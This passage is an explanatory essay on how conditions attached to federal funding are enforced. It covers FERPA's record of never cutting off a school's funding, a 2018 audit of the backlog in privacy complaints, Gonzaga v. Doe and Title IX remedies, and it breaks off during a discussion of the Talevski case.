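# Funding Conditions That Go Unenforced: Student Privacy Law and Its Lessons for AI Rules

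## How conditions on federal money work, and how they are enforced

A funding condition is a duty that a recipient accepts in return for government money. The recipient may be a state, a school, a hospital or a company, and the duty can reach well beyond what the money buys. American universities that take federal funds must give military recruiters the same access to campus as other employers, and libraries that take federal money for internet access must install filtering software. Both examples come from the Congressional Research Service's legal survey *Federal Funding Conditions* (2026).

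Student privacy law in the United States also relies on conditions attached to federal money. The Family Educational Rights and Privacy Act of 1974 (FERPA) governs access to student records and their disclosure. If a recipient breaks the law's conditions, the government can withhold or end the recipient's federal money, which is called a cutoff. No school had its money cut off under FERPA in its first fifty years. Legislators and agencies that want to attach AI duties to grants and contracts must also choose a sanction, and the long record of older funding conditions shows which sanctions recipients take seriously.

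Eloise Pasachoff reported in *Agency Enforcement of Spending Clause Statutes* (2014) that in 2013 federal grants to state and local governments made up almost 16 percent of the federal budget and nearly a quarter of what those governments spent.

### Why Congress pays instead of commanding

The Constitution gives Congress a list of powers and leaves the rest to the states. It also bars Congress from ordering a state to pass or enforce laws on the federal government's behalf. Congress can get around both limits by attaching conditions to money. The Spending Clause lets it tax and spend for the "general Welfare", and since 1936 the Supreme Court has accepted that this spending can serve ends that Congress could not pursue through direct legislation. Congress also attaches conditions for a practical reason. *The Missing Constitutional Law of Executive Conditions* (2026) explains that conditions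 on health care money let the federal government run programs alongside the states, so that federal money pays for a service that state officials know how to manage.

Courts have held that conditions on federal money bind recipients because they consent to them, since a power to spend is not a power to regulate. In the Supreme Court case *Pennhurst State School and Hospital v. Halderman* (1981), Justice William Rehnquist described spending laws as "much in the nature of a contract," in which the state agrees to the terms in exchange for the money.

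In *Landor v. Louisiana Department of Corrections and Public Safety* (2026), the Supreme Court applied the contract comparison to individual employees of a funding recipient. Damon Landor, a Rastafarian, says that Louisiana prison officers shaved his head after he handed them a court ruling that protected his uncut hair. Under a 2000 statute, prison systems that take federal money agree to face certain lawsuits by prisoners over burdens on their religion. Landor sued the officers personally for damages. The Court rejected the claim by six votes to three because only the prison system had made an agreement with the federal government. Justice Neil Gorsuch wrote that Congress can end the funding when a recipient breaks a condition, but that any further sanction needs the knowing and voluntary consent of whoever would bear it.

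Gorsuch conceded that Congress could have achieved its aim by requiring prisons to have their officers sign separate agreements. According to the majority, Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson's dissent treated that concession as proof that the consent requirement is an empty formality. The majority replied that without the requirement, Congress could regulate anyone whose pay includes a little federal money. Whichever side is right, sanctions other than a funding cutoff now take more careful drafting.

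### Clear notice, relatedness and coercion

If a condition on federal money is a contract term, it must be clear enough for the recipient to know what it is agreeing to. This clear-notice rule comes from a case about Pennhurst, a Pennsylvania institution for about 1,200 people with intellectual disabilities. Nobody disputed that staff often abused or drugged the residents. A 1975 federal law contained a "bill of rights" for people with developmental disabilities, including a right to appropriate treatment in the least restrictive setting, and a federal appeals court ruled that Pennsylvania had to comply with it. The Supreme Court reversed, reading the passage as a statement of policy. Other sections of the law used the word "condition", but this one did not. The responsible department had also said that it could not withhold money for violations of the passage. Finally, Pennsylvania had received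 only about $1.6 million in 1976, far too little to pay for the treatment the passage described.

Under the clear-notice rule, Congress must clearly state both the conditions on federal money and the sanctions for violating them. For example, Congress let parents who won special education cases recover "reasonable attorneys' fees as part of the costs", but in 2006 the Supreme Court held that those words did not cover expert witnesses' fees. Appeals courts disagree on whether an agency can fix a vague statute with a regulation. According to the Congressional Research Service, the Fifth Circuit held that later regulations cannot cure an ambiguous statute, while the Eleventh Circuit accepted that they can sometimes fill gaps. *Contract Law for the Spending Clause* (Listwa and Flaherty, 2025) calls the rule's evolution "problematic" and criticizes how lower courts apply it to suits for damages.

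A condition must also bear some relation to the purpose of the money. The leading case is *South Dakota v. Dole*, whose opinion Dinan reprints. South Dakota let 19-year-olds buy weak beer, and Congress in 1984 had told the transportation secretary to withhold part of the highway money of any state with a drinking age below 21. The Supreme Court upheld the law in 1987 because a uniform drinking age makes interstate travel safer. Justice Sandra Day O'Connor dissented. In passages that appear in the National Constitution Center's *South Dakota v. Dole*, she accepted that Congress may insist on safe highways, but not that a tangential link to roads lets it reshape other parts of a state's social and economic life. The Court has never struck down a condition for being unrelated to the spending.

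The last limit is a ban on coercion. South Dakota stood to lose 5 percent of certain highway grants, less than half a percent of its budget, which the justices considered mild encouragement. The Affordable Care Act put more at stake when it expanded Medicaid, the health insurance program for people with low incomes that federal and state governments fund together. A state that refused the expansion also risked its existing Medicaid money, which for most states was more than 10 percent of total revenue. The Court has found a funding condition coercive only in this case, *National Federation of Independent Business v. Sebelius* (2012), where Chief Justice John Roberts called the threat "a gun to the head", in a passage excerpted by the UNC School of Government. Roberts set no threshold below 10 percent, and since few federal programs come near Medicaid's size, the Congressional Research Service's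 *Medicaid and Federal Grant Conditions After NFIB v. Sebelius* (2012) suggested that the ruling might change little for other grants. The ruling may not protect private recipients at all.

Courts developed these doctrines mostly in disputes over conditions that Congress had written into statutes. When an agency adds its own condition, courts must first decide whether Congress gave it the authority to do so. Most cases in which courts have found a condition unrelated to its program involved agency conditions.

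Each limit gives a recipient an argument against enforcement in court. A judge may block a threat to withhold money if the duty is vague or the money has nothing to do with it.

### Four ways to enforce a condition

The remedies differ in who starts them, who pays and who ends up with the money.

| Remedy | Who starts it | Who pays | Who receives the money |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cutoff | The agency that gives the money | The recipient, and often the people it serves | The government keeps it, or in some programs passes it to other recipients |
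| Private lawsuit | The injured person | The violator | The injured person, sometimes with lawyers' fees |
| Administrative penalty | A government agency | The violator | Usually the public treasury |
| Contractual remedy | The other party to the agreement | The party that broke it | The other party |

A funding cutoff comes at the end of a long process. Pasachoff describes agencies starting with technical help and informal negotiation, then moving to a formal compliance agreement or tighter reporting for a "high risk" recipient. If they decide to withhold money, they must usually give written notice and the chance of a hearing, with appeals inside the agency and then in court. Under rules common to federal grant-making agencies, officials may hold back payments until the recipient fixes the problem, suspend or end all or part of the grant, or refuse further awards.

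To sue a violator directly, an injured person needs a legal power called a private right of action. Congress can write one into the statute. If it doesn't, people can sometimes sue state and local officials under Section 1983, a civil rights law from 1871, but only where the funding statute clearly gives rights to individuals. Even people who can sue may not be able to recover money. States are immune from private suits unless they give up that immunity, and in 2011 the Supreme Court held that the prisoners' statute in Landor's case did not make states liable for damages. Since *Landor*, prisoners cannot collect damages from individual officers either, unless the officers have agreed to face such suits.

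An administrative penalty is a fine that an agency sets, subject to court review. Pasachoff notes that some grant programs add one when a recipient deliberately misuses federal money. Under the Supreme Court's reasoning in *Landor*, a fine is valid only if Congress has authority beyond its spending power to regulate the activity, as it does with interstate commerce, or if the recipient accepted the fine as one of the terms of the funding.

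Contractual remedies are what a party to an agreement can claim when the other side breaks it: repayment, damages, termination or an order to perform. An agency that finds misspent grant money can demand it back or subtract it from next year's allocation. This works well for spending violations but poorly when a school spends every dollar correctly and then discloses a pupil's records, because there is no misspent sum to return. A contract can address this by setting in advance the amount owed for a breach. Ending a federal grant for breach is both a contractual termination and a funding cutoff, but a school that cancels a software contract is using a contractual remedy that need not involve federal money.

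### What makes a threat credible

A threat is credible when the enforcer would carry it out and recipients expect that it would. The simplest way to compare threats is by their expected cost:

**expected cost of a violation = chance of a sanction × size of the sanction**

Whether a recipient follows the rule depends on how likely it thinks enforcement is. In an example with invented numbers, a school district receives $20 million a year in federal aid.

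| Sanction | Chance per violation | Size | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cutoff that never happens | 0 | $20,000,000 | $0 |
| Fine in one case out of ten | 0.1 | $50,000 | $5,000 |
| Cutoff in one case out of 4,000 | 0.00025 | $20,000,000 | $5,000 |

The cutoff is 400 times the size of the fine but deters less because the agency never imposes it. If following the rule costs the district $3,000 in staff training, complying is cheaper than risking the fine but not cheaper than risking the cutoff. If the training costs $8,000, risking the fine is also cheaper than complying, and the agency would have to impose the fine in at least 16 cases out of 100 to change that.

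The last row of the table, however, shows that recipients who believed in even a tiny chance of losing everything would have as much reason to comply as those who face a regular fine. They might have more, since a district that can absorb a $50,000 fine may not survive the loss of $20 million. The formula also leaves out legal bills, bad publicity and the trouble of an investigation, all of which can hurt a recipient even when no sanction follows. So a big threat can work without anyone carrying it out, but only while recipients think there is some chance that someone will. The use and threat of cutoffs are widely understood to have helped desegregate Southern schools in the 1960s.

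### The enforcer's dilemma

The usual explanation for an agency not carrying out its threat is that a cutoff hurts the people the rule protects. Suppose that ending the hypothetical district's aid would deprive its pupils of $20 million worth of teaching, and that better protection of their records is worth $200,000 to them. Once the district has broken the rule, an agency that cares about the pupils will not cut off the aid. The district can predict this, so it expects no sanction and has little reason to comply. A $50,000 fine would take at most $50,000 from the pupils in return for $200,000 of protection, so the agency could impose it without leaving them worse off.

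Pasachoff, who wants agencies to threaten cutoffs more often, finds three other explanations in the scholarly literature: respect for state autonomy, grant-making offices that lack the staff to police the grants, and political pressure. She notes that scholars have offered little evidence of what officials think. She answers the concern about harm to beneficiaries by arguing that other sanctions reduce the same budget, since a school that pays damages or returns misspent funds also has less for its pupils. She grants that even a brief loss of funding can lead to job losses and damage services.

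Her strongest argument is that one cutoff may deter other recipients, which can come as close to a violation as they like when they know an agency is reluctant to cut off money. In the invented case, a $20 million cutoff breaks even if it leads a hundred districts to give their pupils protection worth $200,000 per district. The arithmetic is sound, but it is hard to ask an official to act on it, because the loss falls at once on children in one named district, while the gain is a guess about how a hundred others will behave. Those others may well decide that the case was a one-off.

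Smaller cutoffs ease the problem. Withholding half a percent of the district's aid, or $100,000, would harm its pupils less than the protection would benefit them, so the agency could follow through. The sanction would also be hard to challenge as coercive. Agencies have had the power to withhold part of a grant for decades, but Pasachoff found that they rarely withhold any money.

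## FERPA from 1974 to 2024: complaints, findings and no funding cutoffs

Congress passed FERPA in August 1974. Its chief sponsor, Senator James Buckley, objected to "secret school records" that parents could neither see nor correct. *Statement of Cody Venzke* (2025), an American Civil Liberties Union lawyer's testimony to a House subcommittee, quotes Buckley's warning that errors in such records could ruin the job prospects of a student who had no idea they existed.

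### What the two laws require

FERPA covers "education records", meaning records that relate directly to a student and that a school, or someone acting for it, maintains. Parents can inspect these records within 45 days of asking. They can also ask the school to correct a record they think is wrong or misleading, and the school must offer a hearing if it refuses. The school needs a parent's written consent before it gives the records to outsiders. These rights pass to the student at 18 or on entering college. Schools must tell families about the rights every year and keep a log of the outsiders who ask for a student's file.

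The consent rule has many exceptions. A school can share records with another school the student is joining, with government auditors, or with people who need them in a health or safety emergency. It can publish "directory information", such as names and phone numbers, unless parents object. It can also share records with school officials who have a legitimate educational interest. Venzke explains that a software company can count as a school official. To qualify, the company must do work the school would otherwise give its own employees, handle the records under the school's direct control, and use them only for that work.

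FERPA applies to any school, district or college that takes money from an Education Department program. Student aid counts, so a college accepts the law's conditions when its students pay their fees with federal Pell Grants. If one department receives the money, the whole university must comply. FERPA does not apply to a private school that takes none of this money.

Congress enacted the Protection of Pupil Rights Amendment (PPRA) on the same day. It deals with what schools ask pupils, where FERPA deals with what schools keep on file. The U.S. Code's *Protection of pupil rights* lists eight sensitive topics:

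- political beliefs
- mental or psychological problems
- sexual behavior or attitudes
- illegal or demeaning behavior
- critical opinions of close relatives
- confidential relationships, such as those with doctors, lawyers or ministers
- religion
- family income

A school cannot require a pupil to answer a survey on these topics as part of a federally funded education program without a parent's written consent. For other surveys on the same topics, school districts must notify parents and let them opt out. Congress added that duty in 2002, along with similar rules on selling pupils' data and on invasive physical examinations. The privacy office, now the Student Privacy Policy Office, enforces both laws, but its officials have said that FERPA makes up at least 95 percent of their student privacy work.

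### One complaint, step by step

Suppose a school secretary emails a boy's disciplinary file to another pupil's parents, and his mother complains to the U.S. Department of Education's privacy office. The department's FERPA regulations, *34 CFR Part 99*, set out how the office handles her complaint.

The office first checks whether it can take the complaint. Only a parent, or a student who is at least 18 or in college, can file one, so a teacher who noticed the email could not. The mother must file within 180 days of the disclosure, or of when she learned of it or should have, although the office can extend the limit for good cause. She must also allege specific facts that give reasonable cause to believe the school broke the law. A general grievance about the school's attitude to privacy would fail, but a copy of the email with its date and sender would probably be enough.

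If the complaint passes, the office writes to the mother and the school. It sets out the allegations and gives the school a deadline to answer in writing and describe its policies on records. Officials have estimated that an investigation takes about 24 hours of staff time, spread over roughly six months.

The office then sends both sides its findings and the reasons for them. If the school broke the law, the letter lists the specific steps it must take, such as retraining its staff, and gives it a reasonable period to take them voluntarily. Once the school has done so, the office confirms this in writing and the matter ends. The school pays no fine or compensation, and a 2002 Supreme Court ruling made clear that the mother cannot sue under FERPA.

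The education secretary can impose sanctions only if the school misses the deadline. The regulations then allow the secretary to withhold further payments, seek a cease-and-desist order, end the school's eligibility for federal education money, or take any other legally available action, but they do not require any of these steps.

The mother's case has another weakness. The FERPA statute denies funds only to schools with a "policy or practice" of releasing records without consent, so one careless email does not put a school's money at risk. The regulations do not define how many emails make a practice. The mother does not have to allege a policy or practice, and the office can still find that a single disclosure broke the rules and tell the school how to prevent another.

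Under FERPA, the secretary of education may end a school's funding only after finding a violation and determining that "compliance cannot be secured by voluntary means". PPRA contains the same restriction. A school can therefore break the law for years without risking a cutoff, as long as it complies after receiving a findings letter.

### The 2018 audit

The findings letters came very slowly, as the U.S. Department of Education's Office of Inspector General documented in *Office of the Chief Privacy Officer's Processing of Family Educational Rights* (2018). Faster letters could still have put some pressure on schools, since changing a policy takes work and few principals want a letter from a federal investigator.

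The auditors looked at complaints that were open for at least one day in the fiscal year that ended on September 30, 2017. They wanted a random sample that would let them generalize, but the privacy office could not tell them how many complaints it had received in any of the previous three years, or how many were open. Its tracking system, in use since 1997, counted letters instead of complaints. So the auditors pieced together four groups from incomplete records and chose 74 cases.

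| Group | Size of group | Cases reviewed |
|---|---|---|
| Investigations completed in fiscal 2017 | 24 | 24 |
| Investigations open on September 30, 2017 | 285 | 20 |
| Items that the office had marked "inactive" | 172 | 20 |
| Complaints that the office had dismissed | 110 | 10 |

The findings from the 74 cases apply only to those cases. The auditors also did not check whether the office's legal conclusions were correct. Their evidence on delay is stronger, because they reviewed every completed investigation and had dates for all the open ones.

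The 24 completed investigations had taken 2.2 years on average, and none had taken less than 1.1. Of the 285 open ones, 30 percent were more than two years old and 10 percent more than three. The oldest had been open for over six years. By May 2018 the number of open investigations had grown to 344, and the office had closed 17 in nearly eight months. At that pace it would have needed about 13 years to clear the backlog, even with no new complaints. Officials said staff had finished another 31 investigations in fiscal 2017, but managers had not yet approved the closing letters. Even with those counted, the office would have needed more than six years. The office estimated that it was two years behind.

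The chief privacy officer told the auditors that she had seen letters from the 1990s that already apologized for delays of three to four years. In its fiscal 2015 budget request, the office asked for more staff and listed clearing the backlog as the first benefit. It received five new positions, on top of the eight federal employees who had worked on student privacy in 2013. It gave three of the five to a new unit for policy, guidance and training, and also moved one of its most experienced complaint handlers there. The two new employees on the complaints team were beginners, and caseworkers needed at least two years of training before they could resolve complaints alone. The department later objected that the experienced complaint handler had returned to handling complaints part-time.

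The office also handled complaints roughly in the order they arrived, whatever the stakes, except for one that a member of Congress had asked about. That case took just over a year, about six months less than the next fastest.

Sixteen of the 24 completed investigations were about schools disclosing personal information, including medical and disciplinary records, to people who should not have had it. Some complainants reported harm such as bullying, retaliation or the loss of a job.

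### Agora Cyber Charter School

One open investigation in the sample concerned an online charter school that required all of its more than 8,000 students to waive their FERPA rights as a condition of enrollment. The auditors did not name the school, but Herold (2018), in the *Education Week* article *Inspector General Blasts Ed. Dept. on FERPA Enforcement*, identified it as Agora Cyber Charter School in Pennsylvania. The complaint was almost five years old at the end of September 2017. The office closed the investigation in January 2018 after finding the waiver improper.

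This should have been an easy case. The violation was plainly a policy that the school applied to everyone, so nobody had to reconstruct who had sent what to whom. FERPA forbids colleges to require applicants to waive access even to their letters of recommendation as a condition of admission. The school's demand was far broader, covering every right under the law, and presumably each year's new students had to accept it while the complaint waited.

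### What became of the backlog

The department accepted the auditors' finding and all eight of their recommendations. In its written reply of October 2018, it said it had moved staff from the guidance unit to complaints and put a new acting director in charge. It promised a better tracking system within a year, priority for the most serious complaints, and an end to marking unresolved cases "inactive". A spokeswoman told Herold that pending cases had fallen by 43 percent between May and December. Some of that fall probably came from dismissals, since the office had also been catching up on overdue dismissal letters.

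Bruce (2022), a letter from the Inspector General to the chairman of the House education committee, reported that the privacy office had "significantly" reduced the backlog and completed six of the eight recommendations. The office now had 11 caseworkers and could track the number and status of its complaints. It was resolving about a third of open complaints without a formal investigation, for example by mediating between a parent and a school over access to a file. It had not yet settled the legal questions that blocked some cases or finished revising its procedures. The Inspector General began a second audit in September 2021 but closed it, partly because initial work found no area of significant risk and partly because of a staff shortage.

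The letter relies on interviews and limited checks, and it gives no figure for the complaints that remained. It supports the conclusion that the worst delays had ended by 2022, but the Inspector General did not examine whether schools had become more careful.

### The evidence that no school lost its money

The claim that the department has never used its main sanction dates back to at least 2018, when Amelia Vance said in Herold's article that the department had never cut off all federal funds to a school or district over FERPA. At the time, Vance directed education privacy work at the Future of Privacy Forum, a Washington think tank. Herold also quoted the department's spokeswoman, and his article reports no objection from her.

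Vance was speaking in 2018, 44 years after Congress passed the law, about the loss of *all* federal funds. Her statement does not rule out a smaller or temporary withholding that attracted no attention, and it does not cover later years.

For those later years the evidence is indirect. The congressman who wrote to the Inspector General asked what enforcement actions the department took beyond resolving complaints. Bruce's answer in 2022 covered mediation, advice, training, policy work and investigations the office opened itself, and mentioned no withheld money. The Congressional Research Service's *The Family Educational Rights and Privacy Act (FERPA)* (2026) describes the power to withhold or end funding but cites no example of its use. Neither source says outright that a cutoff has never happened, but one would have been relevant to both, and a school losing its federal money over student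 records would have made news. The claim is very probably true for the whole period to 2024, but it rests on one expert's statement and the absence of any known case.

### The five-year ban on vendors

FERPA also has a sanction that doesn't involve withholding federal money. Since 1994, if an outside party passes on student records without consent, or a research organization fails to destroy records it no longer needs for its study, the school must deny that party access to its records. Herold describes this as a ban of up to five years, but the statute sets five years as the minimum. The eCFR, the government's online edition of the regulations, still included the ban in June 2026 under *How does the Secretary enforce decisions?*

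Vance told Herold that no vendor had ever received a ban. Neither Bruce nor the Congressional Research Service's account of FERPA enforcement mentions one. As with cutoffs, the evidence is one clear statement from 2018, and nothing since then contradicts it.

The ban applies only to the school that supplied the records, which must stop sharing records with the offending company, while other schools can continue. A company with a thousand districts as customers would therefore lose one. That district might have to replace its grading and attendance software mid-year, so the sanction could hurt the school more than the company. The regulations also give an offending company a reasonable time to comply voluntarily, but do not specify whether doing so spares it the ban.

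Few such cases were likely to reach the office. Parents rarely know what a software company does with records, and the auditors warned that parents may therefore never complain. The department clarified in 2008 that the office could open investigations without a complaint, but the office did not begin its first such investigation until 2018. It had two under way in May 2022.

### United States v. Miami University

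The government has enforced FERPA in court without withholding a school's funds. The Justice Department sued Miami University in Ohio to stop it from releasing student disciplinary records and won an injunction, a binding court order. The Sixth Circuit Court of Appeals upheld the injunction in 2002.

The case bears on an old disagreement about whether FERPA forbids schools to release student records. Some courts have doubted that it does, because the law says that "no funds shall be made available" to schools that release them. On their view, the law only sets a consequence for the release, and a state's open records law could still require a school to hand over the files. The Congressional Research Service quotes a 2003 Vermont decision that described state and federal courts as "sharply divided" on the issue. The Sixth Circuit upheld the injunction, treating the condition as a promise the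 university had to keep, much as a court might order a party to perform a contract.

An order like this avoids the enforcer's dilemma because it doesn't harm pupils. It works best against a standing policy or a planned release. It would have suited Agora's waiver, but it can do little for the mother whose son's file has already gone out by email. Getting one also requires lawyers from another department and possibly years in court. The Congressional Research Service notes that the Justice Department brings such suits only in relatively limited situations.

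### Why the threat stayed unused

The department had milder options than cutting off all funds, so the common explanation that the sanction is too drastic to use is only partly right. The statute does use the phrase "no funds", but the regulations let the secretary withhold payments under "any applicable program", which appears to allow stopping one grant and leaving the rest. The department could also issue a cease-and-desist order, which takes no money. The severity of a full cutoff cannot explain why it did not withhold a smaller sum.

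Harm to pupils, the root of the enforcer's dilemma, is a better explanation, at least for the lack of full cutoffs. Federal money helped pay to teach the same 8,000 students who had to sign away their rights at Agora. Ending a college's eligibility would also stop students from using Pell Grants there.

The small size of the office explains the delays. Until it finished an investigation, the school received no findings or deadline, so the law's sanctions were not yet available. But staffing cannot fully explain the lack of cutoffs, because none is known to have occurred even after the office gained caseworkers and reduced the backlog.

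The rule that voluntary compliance comes first probably matters most. If every school that received a findings letter eventually made the required changes, the secretary could not lawfully have cut off any of them. The U.S. Department of Education's *OPEPD Functional Statements* describes the same sequence, in which the privacy office negotiates solutions and starts enforcement actions "when warranted". The statute still does not prevent officials from threatening a cutoff, and since 2025 the department has openly warned districts over their policies on pupils' gender identity.

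On this account, the absence of cutoffs could be a sign of success, because schools gave way whenever the office confronted them, but it could equally mean that the office seldom confronted any. Telling which would require knowing how many schools received adverse findings and how long they took to comply. The Inspector General's auditors studied how the office handled complaints, but not whether schools kept the promises they made to get those complaints closed. Vance thought the lack of visible action had led people to assume that FERPA was "toothless", and that even a published letter telling one school to stop would help, since others could learn from it.

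### Misread complaints and quiet compliance

The Electronic Privacy Information Center, an advocacy group, obtained complaint files from the Education Department and concluded that the department had failed to investigate many of the complaints. But the privacy blog PogoWasRight reviewed the same files and found that most of the uninvestigated complaints had not warranted an investigation, often because the complainant had misunderstood the law.

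Some parents complained that a school had shared a file with its own staff, which FERPA allows. Others wanted copies of records, but the law usually guarantees only a chance to inspect them. Some objected that a teacher or administrator had revealed personal information they knew firsthand, which FERPA does not cover because it protects records. Parents who wanted a school to change a record could have a hearing and add a statement to the file, but could not force the change. Still others filed after the 180-day limit or did not clearly describe what had happened.

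This is a fair defense of many dismissals, though it relies on the office's own letters rejecting the complaints. Some of those rejections also depended on the office's broad reading of "school official", a term the statute does not define. The defense does not excuse the backlog, because the 285 open investigations the auditors counted were complaints the office had already screened and decided to investigate.

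Schools may also follow FERPA without much fear of losing money. Teachers and registrars may see confidentiality as part of the job, and many schools must obey state privacy laws too. According to Bruce, the department's privacy helpdesk answered about 3,000 questions a year. Some came from parents and students, but the number suggests that plenty of people were trying to get the rules right.

The department has published one partial test of compliance, a staff review of school districts' websites. The U.S. Department of Education's *Student Privacy Update* (2021) reports that, in the first two years, 54 percent of the districts reviewed had posted the annual FERPA notice and 29 percent had posted their PPRA policy. These figures understate compliance, because a district may send the FERPA notice home on paper. They are still weak evidence that schools comply despite the lack of funding cutoffs,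 since posting a notice takes little effort. They are also weak evidence of how often schools release records without consent, which was the subject of two thirds of the investigations that the office completed in fiscal 2017.

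## Gonzaga University v. Doe: why families cannot sue under FERPA

The mother whose son's disciplinary file went to the wrong family can complain to the privacy office, but she cannot sue the school under FERPA. The Supreme Court ruled out such suits in 2002 in Gonzaga University v. Doe, a case about a man who wanted to teach in an elementary school.

### A rumor and a jury award

John Doe, a pseudonym used in court, studied education at Gonzaga University, a private university in Spokane, Washington. The state required every new teacher to have an affidavit of good moral character from a dean of their college. According to the Supreme Court's opinion in *Gonzaga University v. John Doe* (2002), Roberta League, the university's teacher certification specialist, overheard one student tell another in October 1993 that Doe had committed sexual misconduct against a female undergraduate. League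 began an investigation and contacted the state certification agency, naming Doe and discussing the allegations. Doe first learned of this in March 1994, when League and others told him he would not get the affidavit.

Friedman (2002), a student journalist who covered the Supreme Court hearing, reported that Doe's lawyer called the allegations unsubstantiated rumors and that both sides agreed Gonzaga had violated FERPA.

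Doe sued Gonzaga and League in state court, and the jury awarded him $1,155,000, including $450,000 for the FERPA claim ($150,000 in compensation and $300,000 in punitive damages). The other $705,000 was for claims under Washington tort and contract law, which the Supreme Court did not review. A family whose school leaks a file may therefore still have a claim under state law, depending on the state.

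### What Section 1983 does

FERPA contains no private right of action, as Doe accepted, so he relied on Section 1983. Congress passed that law in 1871, when white supremacists, sometimes helped by local officials, were attacking freed slaves across the South. It lets people sue anyone who uses state authority to deprive them of "rights" under the Constitution "and laws" of the United States. In *Maine v. Thiboutot* (1980), the Supreme Court held that "laws" includes ordinary federal statutes, so a family could recover welfare payments that a state agency had wrongly withheld.

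Section 1983 lets a plaintiff sue to enforce a right, but the right itself has to come from another law. Between 1981 and 2002, the Court found such rights in only two spending laws. One capped the rent of public housing tenants, and the other set payment standards for hospitals that treated Medicaid patients. Both laws entitled people to money, and neither gave them an adequate way to complain to a federal agency.

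Private universities do not usually act with state authority, but the Washington courts decided that League had, because she gave the information to state officials for a state licensing decision. The Supreme Court assumed without deciding that they were right.

### Why the Court rejected the suit

Seven justices ruled against Doe, and four of them joined Chief Justice William Rehnquist's opinion. Rehnquist wrote that Section 1983 protects only rights that Congress has conferred unambiguously, and that a law does not create such a right merely by benefiting someone.

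Rehnquist began with FERPA's wording. In the sentence Doe relied on, Congress tells the education secretary that "no funds shall be made available" to schools with certain practices. Title VI of the Civil Rights Act, which bars race discrimination in federally funded programs, by contrast provides that "no person" shall suffer discrimination. Rehnquist considered FERPA's sentence "two steps removed" from the interests of individual students because it is an instruction to an official about a school's funding.

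The same sentence concerns a "policy or practice" of releasing records, and a school can keep its funding as long as it complies "substantially". Rehnquist concluded that compliance with FERPA depends on a school's conduct as a whole, not on whether it has treated each student properly.

His remaining argument was that Congress had already provided a way to deal with violations by telling the secretary to set up a review board and an office where students could send complaints. Four months after passing FERPA, Congress also kept most of this work out of the department's regional offices because it feared they would interpret the law differently. Rehnquist thought it implausible that the same Congress wanted thousands of federal and state judges to interpret it.

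Justice Stephen Breyer, joined by Justice David Souter, rejected the demand for unambiguous wording but agreed that Congress had not intended private suits. He worried that FERPA's definition of "education records" was so broad that schools would not know what they could reveal. The threat of damages might then stop them from making sensible disclosures, for instance about people who would be working with young children, as in Doe's case.

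### The dissent and the complaint office

Justice John Paul Stevens, joined by Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg, pointed out that FERPA refers to rights repeatedly, starting with its title. Parents have "the right to inspect and review" records, and the consent rule depends on the written consent of an individual student's parents. Stevens saw no conflict between an individual right and the words "policy or practice". People who sue a city under Section 1983 must also show that a policy or custom caused the violation, but they are still enforcing their own rights. He added that every federal appeals court that had expressly decided the question had allowed FERPA suits.

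Rehnquist answered that the word "rights" proved little, because Congress wrote FERPA six years before *Thiboutot* established that statutes could support such suits. That is a fair point about what Congress expected in 1974, but it undermines his own test, because if Congress could not have foreseen these suits, it had no reason to choose the wording the Court later required.

The majority's argument is strongest for the disclosure rules, the only FERPA provisions it ruled on. The access rules explicitly give parents a "right," although they too do so in a sentence about withholding funds. The Congressional Research Service nevertheless reads the decision as barring all Section 1983 suits under FERPA.

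Rehnquist's argument about the complaint office looks weaker given its record. The office already had a history of long delays when the Court ruled. Stevens objected that complainants had no guaranteed access to a formal hearing or a court, and that the office could choose whether to pursue a complaint. Even a quick investigation would have done little for Doe, because the office could tell Gonzaga to change its procedures but could not compensate him. The American Civil Liberties Union made this point in a brief supporting Doe, and argued that withholding federal money was not a realistic deterrent.

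In Rehnquist's defense, the question was what Congress intended, and an office can fail at a job that Congress meant it to do alone. But he also relied on the office to distinguish Doe from the tenants and hospitals who had no comparable federal remedy, and that distinction does little for a person who has already lost a teaching career.

The ruling also left FERPA with few authoritative interpretations. According to the Congressional Research Service, courts now more often interpret the law in side disputes, such as whether one party to a lawsuit may see school records. Parents can still sue under Section 1983 if they can frame their complaint as a constitutional claim, as in the 2026 case *Mirabelli v. Bonta*.

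### Title IX: the same threat, with lawsuits

Schools that violate Title IX, the 1972 law against sex discrimination in federally funded education, can also lose their federal funding, and Congress did not expressly let victims sue them. In *Cannon v. University of Chicago* (1979), a woman rejected by two medical schools argued that their age limits kept women out. The Supreme Court let her sue, reasoning that one applicant should not have to prove discrimination so pervasive that a university deserved to lose all its federal money.

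Stevens wrote that opinion too. He said the Court would have had far less reason to allow the suit if Congress had worded Title IX as a ban on giving public money to schools that discriminate. FERPA is worded that way, and in 2002 Rehnquist quoted the passage to support his ruling.

In *Franklin v. Gwinnett County Public Schools* (1992), a Georgia high school student said that a teacher had sexually harassed and abused her, and that school officials knew and did little. The Education Department found that the district had violated Title IX, but closed the case after the teacher and the principal left and the school adopted a grievance procedure. The Supreme Court held that the student could still sue for damages. Under FERPA, an equivalent case would have ended when the department closed its file, because families cannot sue.

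In *Gebser v. Lago Vista Independent School District* (1998), the Court made damages much harder to win. A Texas teacher had sexually abused a pupil without the district's knowledge. The justices held, five to four, that a district owes damages only if an official with the power to stop the abuse actually knew of it and responded with deliberate indifference. The department must warn a school and let it correct a violation before cutting off funds, and the majority thought it would be strange for a court to award damages against a school that had never had that chance.

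A student who meets this standard can win compensation, a court order and lawyers' fees, but not punitive damages. The Court ruled those out for private suits under Title VI in *Barnes v. Gorman*, three days before it decided Doe's case, and courts apply the same remedies to Title IX.

*Cummings v. Premier Rehab Keller* (2022) narrowed the remedies further. Jane Cummings, who is deaf and legally blind, asked a Texas physical therapy practice for a sign language interpreter. It refused and suggested written notes, lip reading or gestures. She sued under two laws that forbid disability discrimination by recipients of federal money. The Court held, six to three, that she could not recover damages for emotional distress. Chief Justice John Roberts reasoned from the comparison to contracts that damages for a breach do not usually cover distress. Breyer replied in dissent that contract damages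 do cover distress when it is the likely result of a breach, as when an undertaker mishandles a body.

Many lower courts have since applied *Cummings* to Title IX. The ruling would especially limit privacy cases, since humiliation is often the main harm. If Congress let families sue over FERPA violations as they can under Title IX, Doe could still claim the earnings he lost as a teacher. The mother in the email example might recover the cost of a few counseling sessions for her son, but she could not recover damages for his shame.

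### Talevski and Medina

After Doe's case, lawyers for some recipients of federal funds argued that no spending law could support a Section 1983 suit. The Supreme Court rejected that argument in *Health and Hospital Corporation of Marion County v. Talevski* (2023). The family of a man with dementia said an Indiana nursing home had used drugs to restrain him and transferred him without proper notice. The Court let the suit proceed because the federal nursing home law expressly gives residents a "right to be free from" unnecessary restraints and lists the notice rules under "transfer and discharge rights".

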